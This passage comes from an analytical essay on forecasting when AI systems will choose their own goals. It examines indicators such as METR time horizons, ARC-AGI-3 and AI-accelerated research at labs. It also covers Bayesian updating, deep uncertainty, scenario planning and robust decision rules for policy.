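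Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. They used interviews in which 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience had named the main limitations of machine learning. *Artificial Canaries* gives three candidates from the resulting map: representing the world in separate parts that can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows without the experts and describe the map as far from definitive.

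Five years later, it is hard to say whether the candidate canary for memory has been reached. Coding agents save notes in files and read them back, which partly fits the description, but Cremer and Whittlestone did not specify what score would count as reaching it. A canary therefore still needs a measurable definition before anyone can use it as an indicator.

"Artificial Canaries" suggests setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, or early warning sign, since missing a major development would be worse than monitoring some false alarms. That is sensible for deciding what to monitor, but forecasters should then change their probabilities less when any one canary appears. The method also assumes some delay between the canary and the event, though the paper concedes that progress after a canary could be very rapid. It also warns that a good map of the missing steps could help someone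 build the technology sooner.

For AI that sets its own goals, the list of milestones might be more useful than the canaries (early warning signs) chosen from it. Much of the uncertainty about the date comes from not knowing how many steps are missing, and hardly anyone seems to have asked a varied group of experts about this.

### Time horizons

The best-known indicator of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, the curve has the form

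$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When a task's length $t$ equals the model's horizon $h$, the chance of success is 50%. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks and 94% of 1-hour tasks.

The time horizon of the best models has risen quickly. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, puts it at about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. METR then measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When METR added that model to its tracker in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the expanded set of tasks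 as nearly saturated.

METR has since raised the upper limit of what its tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of public models in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added some tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Comparisons between results from before and after the change need care. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how well the curve fits, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

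The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often read it as the time an AI can work unattended. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-week horizon might therefore need only a day or two for a task that takes a person two weeks, and finishing it wouldn't show that the model could keep a goal for weeks.

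The horizon is also a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark trends had suggested figures 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hold the success rate down. Even so, Naam gives good reasons not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a date for real projects.

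For goal-setting AI, the bigger problem is that METR designed the original tasks to be well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. A longer horizon therefore shows that an AI can carry out more of a project that someone else has defined. Reaching the milestone also requires that ability, so a short horizon would be good evidence that arrival isn't near, but a long one is much weaker evidence that it is.

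### Finding a goal that nobody stated

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, comes closer to testing goals. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar environment, like a small video game, without giving it the rules or the conditions for winning. The agent has to experiment, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the environments.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, but that harness used memory-management features OpenAI had designed, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

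The score can be reproduced, but it depends heavily on the software around the model. It also rose from almost zero to well over half in six months, so any warning it gave of goal-setting AI might be short, and the test may soon be unable to measure further improvement.

Working out a hidden goal is also different from choosing one. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers fixed each goal in advance, and the agent has to infer it. That skill would help the laboratory AI interpret "do useful chemistry", since it has to guess what chemists value. But when two projects are both useful, the AI has to decide which one to spend the next six weeks on, because there is no hidden answer to discover.

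### AI that does AI research

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. Agents that took over research might start choosing its direction, which would be direct evidence that they choose their own tasks. Or they might only make general progress faster, so that a milestone six years away at the old pace would be three years away at twice the pace. Faster progress would bring goal-setting AI nearer only if goal-setting depends on general progress.

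Anthropic's index may not be direct evidence that AI is setting its own goals. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and leading a piece of work can mean running it after someone else has decided it's worth doing. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If newer models rate their own kind of work more generously, the index would rise even if nothing else changed.

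For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

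The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and growth may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increases in spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. That may be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Readers can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

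In informal polls, employees gave more dramatic estimates, putting their productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The review is clearer about who chooses the work. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions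 to training on its own.

A company can also disagree with outsiders about whether it has crossed its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An indicator like this needs an impartial party to decide whether it has been met, as well as a definition.

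In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities". In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running finished models. People defined all these tasks, so the success rates could approach 100% without an agent ever choosing a research question.

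Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own questions. Still, the agents failed at the part that required judgement, even though people had chosen the questions for them.

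Some forecasters combine many such measurements. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assembled benchmarks of coding, reproducing papers and training models, and concluded that there is at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He accepts that each benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. Combining benchmarks helps when their flaws differ, but most of his examples have the same flaw, because someone other than the AI set the task. In one example, a team of agents beat a human-designed method on a safety problem after a researcher had given them a direction. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because most AI research is methodical engineering.

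### Signs closer to choosing

In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. This task comes closer to the missing ability because doing it well requires a model to decide what is worth measuring. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The news site adds that reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

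METR could set the same task every year, and a rise in the share of useful designs would be better evidence about how AI chooses goals than another doubling of the time horizon. But the judges all work at one organisation and may have similar tastes. They should also rate designs by people, without knowing which designs came from people and which from AI, because human researchers have many useless ideas too.

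In no-task experiments, an agent chooses its own activities, and at least one of these experiments is easy to repeat. Cloos and colleagues ran their island with several models and counted how many different activities each agent took up as the hours passed. For the count, a language model labelled the recordings using a fixed list of activities, which the researchers had drawn up after watching agents on the island. A truly new activity would therefore not raise the count, even though the count is meant to detect novelty. The researchers have also published their software and the island's secrets, so future models may learn about the block-making rock in training instead of discovering it.

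The time before an agent goes idle would be harder to inflate by accident. Without hourly restarts, the island agents went idle after a few hours, whereas the working milestone requires weeks of activity. A laboratory could plot this gap over time by repeating the experiment every six months with the same prompt on a new island. It would also have to score what the agents did, since an agent could stay active for a month just by laying stones in patterns.

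Another candidate is the share of agents' work that they start themselves. To calculate it, a company would have to trace every task back to the original request. Suppose the laboratory's agents worked 1,000 hours in a month. Chemists directly requested 700 of those hours, agents assigned 250 hours to other agents to fulfill the chemists' requests, and an agent with a broad mandate spent 50 hours on a project it had picked. The agents started 5% of the work themselves, even though people directly requested only 70%.

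No company seems to publish this figure. OpenAI's update shows that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but it doesn't show who had the ideas. The share would also depend more on permission than on ability, since a company could raise it quickly by telling idle agents to find something to do. It would be more informative alongside a second number, such as how many of the projects the agents chose themselves people later continue.

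The number of people and amount of money devoted to goal-setting research could change before any test score does, because laboratories hire before they publish. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest automatically collecting new publications that bear on each canary. Companies could track this research better from their own records. OpenAI reported that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, so it could presumably report the same figure for work on agents that choose their own tasks. No public value is known for that figure or for the self-initiated share. A rise would be a warning mainly if goal-setting needs its own breakthroughs rather than arriving as a by-product of general ability.

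### How much one sign should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the working milestone will arrive within five years. Later, in a blind review, chemists rate the laboratory AI's project proposals as highly as their colleagues'. The forecaster thinks this result is three times as likely if arrival is near as if it isn't.

Bayes' rule says how to combine the two numbers. If $N$ means that arrival is near and $S$ means that the sign has appeared, then

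$$\frac{P(N \mid S)}{P(\text{not } N \mid S)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(S \mid N)}{P(S \mid \text{not } N)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The starting odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

If arrival is near in 20 of 100 possible futures, and the sign appears in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 80, then it appears in 12 futures where arrival is near and 16 where it isn't. Arrival is therefore near in 12 of the 28 futures with the sign, or 43%. If the sign doesn't appear, arrival is near in 8 of the remaining 72, so the probability should fall to 11%. A forecaster who would raise an estimate because the proposals were good therefore has to lower it if a fair test finds they are bad.

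The ratio of three is a guess, though, because there are no past arrivals to estimate it from. The sign may also be unrelated to goal-setting, perhaps because models have learned to write proposals that chemists like. Suppose there is an even chance of this, and that an unrelated sign would appear in 60% of futures whether or not arrival was near. The sign then appears in 12 of the 20 futures where arrival is near. Among the other 80, it appears in 8 of the 40 where it is informative and 24 of the 40 where it isn't. Arrival is therefore near in 12 of the 44 futures with the sign, or 27%, so doubt about the sign removes more than two-thirds of the increase.

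Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 3 and 1, would give 2 and a probability of 33%. This is too high because a meaningless sign is common in futures where arrival isn't near, so seeing the sign is itself some evidence that it is meaningless. Doubt about a sign's strength can also raise the estimate, if the sign might be much stronger than expected. A forecaster who could say only that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 6 would have a range of probabilities from 27% to 60%.

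METR's review of Anthropic is hard to weigh as evidence because its analysis allows a speed-up of either 1.1 or 2.9 times, and the larger figure would be far more surprising if progress were steady. Observers also differed in how much they learned from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and writes that the report moved many people towards earlier dates. thezvi himself made only minor changes, because he had already made the major ones when the companies reported similar things. Treating the companies' claims and METR's review as separate signs would count much of the same evidence twice.

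It is also easy to count the same evidence twice when using benchmarks. Suppose the probability that arrival is near starts at 20%, and two signs are each three times as likely to appear if it is near as if it isn't. Seeing both would raise the probability to 69% if they are independent, but only to 43% if the second always appears with the first. Time horizons, OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index all rise when agents get better at software, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single sign. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends relying on several imperfect signals instead of a single definitive one. This works best when the signals can fail for different reasons, so a time horizon, a blind test of proposals and a repeated no-task experiment would make a better set than three more coding benchmarks.

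At the end of November 2026, measurements of how well AI carries out tasks are high or rising fast, while those closest to goal choice are poor or missing.

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest value | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of assigned task that an AI completes half the time | At least 16 hours in May 2026, before METR added longer tasks | Measures execution only |
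| ARC-AGI-3 | Finding and reaching an unstated goal | 62.7% in September 2026, Standard harness | Designers fixed the goals |
| Anthropic's index | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Speed-up in the growth of benchmark scores | About 1.9 times in October 2026 | Covers easily checked tasks, and Anthropic redacted key evidence |
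| OpenAI's task success rate | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone | 46% in October 2026 | OpenAI grades itself, and people set the priorities |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Whether a paper's authors accept agents' answers to its question | Neither of two results in July 2026 | Tiny sample |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Judgement about what is worth measuring | No useful designs in November 2026 | All the judges work at METR |
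| Repeated no-task experiments | What agents choose to do, and for how long | A few hours before island agents flagged without restarts | No regular series, and prompts may steer the agents |
| Self-initiated share of agent work | How much work agents start themselves | No known public figure | Depends on permission |
| Research inputs | People and money working on goal-setting | No known public figure | Could miss arrival as a by-product |

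## How can forecasts be made and used when the uncertainty is this deep?

Nobody can yet use the indicators of late 2026 to predict a date for the working milestone, because there is no earlier case to compare them with. But governments writing rules for laboratory AIs and companies planning their research have to act on some view of when the milestone might come.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

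In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) explained why people know the odds of some events much better than others. The chance of rolling a six can be worked out from the shape of the die, without rolling it. The chance that a building will burn down can't be worked out this way, but an insurer can count the fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because no other case is similar enough to count, and has to rely on what Knight called an estimate.

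Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. The arrival of goal-setting AI is close to his example of a manufacturer deciding whether to expand, who has no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Davidson uses base rates, treating it more like a building fire, whose odds insurers can estimate from records of similar buildings. But forecasters can't agree on which past technologies are similar enough to use.

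Knight thought people could still use judgment in such cases. He thought the factory and the fire differed only in degree, and that people probably always have some basis for comparison. He also noticed that the manufacturer makes two judgments, one about how the investment will turn out and another about how far to trust the first. He thought people's actions depend as much on the second judgment as on the first.

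Deep uncertainty is a broader idea because it includes disagreement between people. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as analysts not knowing, or the parties to a decision not agreeing on, which models describe the forces at work, what probabilities to use in them, or how to value the outcomes. Two officials making a decision together therefore face deep uncertainty even if each is certain of a different arrival date for goal-setting AI. Such AI also raises disagreement about how to value outcomes. A drug company might welcome an AI that picks its own chemistry projects, while people who live downstream of the laboratory might not.

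### A weighted mixture

Goal-setting might come as a by-product of general ability, need breakthroughs of its own, or depend mainly on permission. A forecaster who can't choose between these accounts can make a forecast under each one, then average the forecasts, giving more weight to the more plausible accounts. If $w_i$ is the weight on account $i$ and $P_i$ is the chance of arrival if that account is right, then

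$$P = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose the median wait is 4 years on the by-product account and 25 years on the breakthrough account. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median wait of $m$ years means the chance of arrival within ten years is $1 - 2^{-10/m}$, which is 82% for the first account and 24% for the second. Suppose also that the ten-year chance is 10% on the permission account. Two forecasters accept all of this but weight the accounts differently.

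| Account | Chance within ten years | First forecaster's weight | Adds | Second forecaster's weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | 82% | 60% | 49 points | 20% | 16 points |
| Breakthrough | 24% | 20% | 5 points | 40% | 10 points |
| Permission | 10% | 20% | 2 points | 40% | 4 points |
| Mixture | | | 56% | | 30% |

The forecasters agree about what would happen under each account, yet one thinks arrival within ten years is more likely than not and the other thinks it is unlikely. If the yearly chance of arrival is also constant under the permission account, the first forecaster's median wait is about 8 years and the second's is about 26. They differ only because they weight the accounts differently, and no data determine those weights. A forecaster can give reasons for 60% or for 20%, but can't count past cases in which one account or another turned out to be right.

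If ten years pass without an arrival, the by-product account will be much less plausible, because it implies that an early arrival is likely. By Bayes' rule, the first forecaster's weight on it should fall from 60% to 24%, and the second's from 20% to 5%. They would then put the chance of an arrival in the following ten years at 32% and 20%. Waiting would roughly halve the gap between their forecasts, but that is little help to anyone who has to decide now.

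A mixture also assumes that the list of accounts is complete. Lempert and colleagues point out that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Suppose the first forecaster sets aside 10% for an account nobody has thought of. Since nobody can say how soon the milestone would come under that account, the 56% becomes a range of 50% to 60%.

### Ranges and conditions

A forecaster who can't defend one set of weights can report a range of probabilities instead. In the illustration, the probability ranges from 10% to 82% across all possible weights, which is too wide for most purposes. If people can agree to give the by-product account a weight between 20% and 60%, and split the rest evenly among the other accounts, the range narrows to between 30% and 56%.

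Whether this range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if the milestone arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 2/10, or 20%. The whole range is above that, so both forecasters would buy it. If the precaution costs $4.5 million, the threshold is 45%, which is inside the range. The decision then depends on the weights, so it makes sense to spend time on them.

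*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the US research organisation RAND published in April 2026, recommends asking conditional questions about how the expected dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. People can't learn from a single figure or a range what they could do to change the outcome. A decision maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance, for example, learns little about whether a given policy would make it 15% or 25%. RAND thinks this is partly why decision makers have seldom used forecasts.

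A forecaster might give a 45% chance that AI will set its own goals within ten years if companies start giving agents broad mandates and 15% if they don't, with a 60% chance that they do. The overall chance is $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.15$, or 33%. The two conditional forecasts are more useful to a regulator than the 33%, but the 30-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of banning broad mandates. Companies will be keener to grant such mandates if agents are already good at choosing projects, so part of the gap reflects better agents rather than the mandates themselves. To estimate the effect of a ban, the regulator needs a forecast that assumes one is in place.

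Conditional questions can also be linked in a tree, where each answer determines the next question. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) reports that the political scientist Philip Tetlock and his team have been mapping uncertainties about AI this way to help experts disagree more productively. A tree for the laboratory AI might start with whether its proposals match chemists' in a blind test by 2028. Two people can find out what they disagree about by comparing their answers on each branch.

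### What RAND's review found

Language models wrote most of RAND's review from outlines and direction supplied by researchers, who checked and revised the text over dozens of rounds. The researchers found that drafts sometimes cited papers that didn't exist or overstated how confident a source was, and they say they checked every reference against the original. RAND also says the review isn't systematic, because most of the forecasting literature is on blogs, forums and prediction platforms. The review is therefore a better guide to the main arguments than to how much evidence there is for each.

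RAND found that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from, because AGI hasn't arrived. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and outsiders can't continuously monitor what new models can do. Small teams built the most influential forecasting models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them or find their flaws. Of the signals it considered, RAND rated trends in computing power and investment as the most robust and predictions of specific dates as among the least robust.

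These gaps are wider for AI that sets its own goals, for which there are hardly any forecasts to test. The RAND review mainly defines AGI by how well a system performs economically valuable work, and says this leaves out the autonomous pursuit of goals. An AI could meet that definition by doing every job people assign it, even if it never chose a job itself.

### Scenarios and robust decisions

People can also plan without first settling the probabilities. In scenario planning, a group writes different stories about the future, usually three or four, and tests its plans against each. In one common procedure, described by Lempert and colleagues, the group starts with the decision it has to make, lists the outside forces that could affect it, and builds the stories around the forces that are both important and uncertain.

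For the laboratory AI, two such forces are whether AI learns to judge projects well and whether companies give it broad mandates. Combining them gives four stories. In one, AI could choose excellent projects by 2029, but nobody lets it. In another, companies give broad mandates to agents that spend their budgets on pointless experiments. A forecaster who thinks only about the arrival date could easily miss this second story, because the milestone never arrives. Regulators would still have to deal with the agents.

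Lempert and colleagues say scenarios helped Shell respond faster to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s, because its managers had already thought through such a fall. But they add that any small set of scenarios is bound to be wrong, and that scenario planning gives no systematic way to compare actions. Groups can also avoid scenarios they dislike. A UN climate panel produced 40 scenarios for the twenty-first century, but because its report needed consensus, none was deeply unpleasant.

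Robust decision making is an attempt to fix these problems with computers. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. In the 2003 version, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each pairing one guess about how the world works with one strategy. Analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of these futures, judged by the values of everyone involved. They then search for futures where it fails and revise it. When Lempert and colleagues tried this on sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as new information comes in.

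A small version of this analysis can be done on paper. Suppose a government has to decide how to oversee laboratory AIs that choose their own projects. It could wait until one exists, or set up a full licensing system now. It could also pay a small team to test new models every year and draft rules in advance, then expand the effort if the test results justify it. The table gives the total of spending and harm in millions of dollars. All figures are invented, and "early" means within ten years.

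| Choice | Total cost if arrival is early | Total cost if arrival is late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Full licensing now | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Small team that can expand | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the same future. If AI that sets its own goals arrives early, waiting costs 100 and the best choice, licensing, costs 30, so waiting has a regret of 70. Licensing does badly if that AI arrives late, because the government pays for it for decades and the rules no longer fit the machines. The small team never costs much more than the best choice.

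The team also does well if the government uses probabilities. If $p$ is the chance of early arrival, the expected cost is $20 + 20p$ for the team, $50 - 20p$ for licensing and $40 + 60p$ for waiting. The team is cheapest whenever $p$ is below 75%. The forecasters who gave 56% and 30% would both choose the team, even though their dates differ by almost two decades.

This result depends on how quickly the team can expand. If expanding takes three years and the AI arrives in two, the team might cost 80 instead of 40 when arrival is early. Licensing is then the better choice when $p$ is above 37.5%, and the two forecasters disagree again. RAND warns that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it recommends wouldn't be ready in time. A government in this position could gain more from finding out how to expand the team in six months than from another survey of arrival dates.

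The cost figures are also debatable. If the milestone never arrived, waiting would have been the cheapest choice. RAND notes that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution, and that the costs of premature rules are hard to count because nobody can list the research those rules prevented. Someone who thinks licensing would stop useful chemistry should raise its cost in both columns, which strengthens the case for the small team. But if even the team's draft rules would deter laboratories from useful work, the team could lose its advantage over waiting.

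### Plans with triggers

The small team is an example of an adaptive plan, which sets out in advance what to watch and when to reconsider. RAND suggests two triggers for revising plans that assume AGI will arrive late: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The first trigger may already have been met if the easily checked software projects that Redwood Research describes count, but RAND doesn't say whether they do. The second is harder to judge because Anthropic's figure for August, though well below 50% at 26%, is for research that Claude "leads", which isn't the same as research that is substantially automated. If a government adopted these triggers without defining them further, its officials would probably disagree about whether they had been met.

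The RAND review warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional examinations and many other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what they mean when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The warning is compatible with triggers that require somebody to reopen the plan by a fixed date without dictating the outcome. The weakness of such triggers is that whoever reopens the plan can decide to do nothing.

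Neither of RAND's triggers concerns the choice of goals, so a plan for goal-setting AI needs at least one that does. The blind comparison of the laboratory AI's proposals with chemists' proposals is a good candidate, but it can give false alarms. Suppose an AI with poor judgment has a 5% chance of passing each yearly test by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is then $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Requiring two passes in a row cuts this to about 2%, but it delays the response to a real pass by a year. An easy response, such as a review meeting, can follow the first pass, while a more burdensome one, such as licensing, can wait for the second.

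The best trigger also depends on the plan's purpose. RAND recommends basing security measures on what AI has been shown to do, even before anyone sells it, and basing economic measures such as retraining on observed effects. A limit on which chemicals the laboratory AI can order should therefore come before it starts choosing its own projects in earnest, while help for chemists who lose their jobs can be set up in advance and started later.

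### Should forecasters give numbers at all?

Tetlock is the best-known defender of giving numbers even when uncertainty is great. As Dardaman and Gupta describe his approach, forecasters define a question precisely, state a probability and the assumptions behind it, and later check the result. Other people can then challenge the assumptions, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers for a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and their team beat even the intelligence analysts. He also argues that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, because every important decision assumes something about what will happen.

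Lempert and colleagues object to weighing outcomes by their probabilities when planning for the distant future, because nobody has a sound basis for those probabilities. They accept that this method is the only logically consistent way to decide when the usual assumptions hold. But a plan that is ideal for one forecast may fail badly if the forecast is wrong. They also expect people with a stake in the decision to choose probabilities that support what they already want. In the illustration, a company that wants light rules could give the by-product account a 20% probability, a campaigner who wants strict rules could give it 60%, and both could cite respectable papers.

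Other critics doubt that probabilities suit such questions at all. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) reports the view that real uncertainties are often too complex to fit into neat probabilities. Pilditch's own worry is that organisations can come to trust language models' advice on hard problems without good reason, because errors are difficult to detect. Trust in a human forecaster who gives a figure of 56% for 2036 could grow in the same way, since nobody will be able to show for ten years that the figure was poor.

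Tetlock's side can fairly answer the charge that people will choose convenient numbers by pointing out that they can choose convenient words just as easily, and that words are harder to check. A campaigner who says that goal-setting AI is coming "soon" never has to defend a figure such as 60%. Tetlock also doesn't ask for false precision. One of his rules is to distinguish as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits, but no more, which would rule out an answer such as 56.3%.

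The critics have a stronger case against the claim that every decision contains a forecast. A government that chooses the small team assumes only that the chance of early arrival is below 75%. It doesn't need to believe a specific figure, such as 30% or 56%, so it can act sensibly while admitting that it doesn't know the chance.

The argument about scoring is harder to settle. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives within ten years, the forecaster who said 56% scores 0.19 and the one who said 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.31 and 0.09. Either way, one result is very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, and it comes too late to help with the decision.

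Forecasters can get feedback sooner by answering questions about the next six to 24 months, as RAND recommends. Feedback seems to help some forecasters. RAND cites a 2021–2023 experiment in which researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on AI tests. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Skill at short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

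Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. RAND points out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became partly self-fulfilling because chip companies planned to keep up with it. A widely quoted forecast of 56% could bring goal-setting AI nearer by persuading investors to fund it, and the forecaster would then score better for an outcome the forecast helped cause.

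On balance, forecasters should give numbers, because without them people still rely on the same guesses, which are then harder to criticise. But much of the criticism of a single figure such as "56%" is fair. "Between 30% and 56%, depending mostly on whether good judgment comes with general ability" is more useful, because readers can see what the forecaster doesn't know and which evidence would help. Decision makers can then check whether their plan works at both ends of the range before they ask anyone to narrow it.
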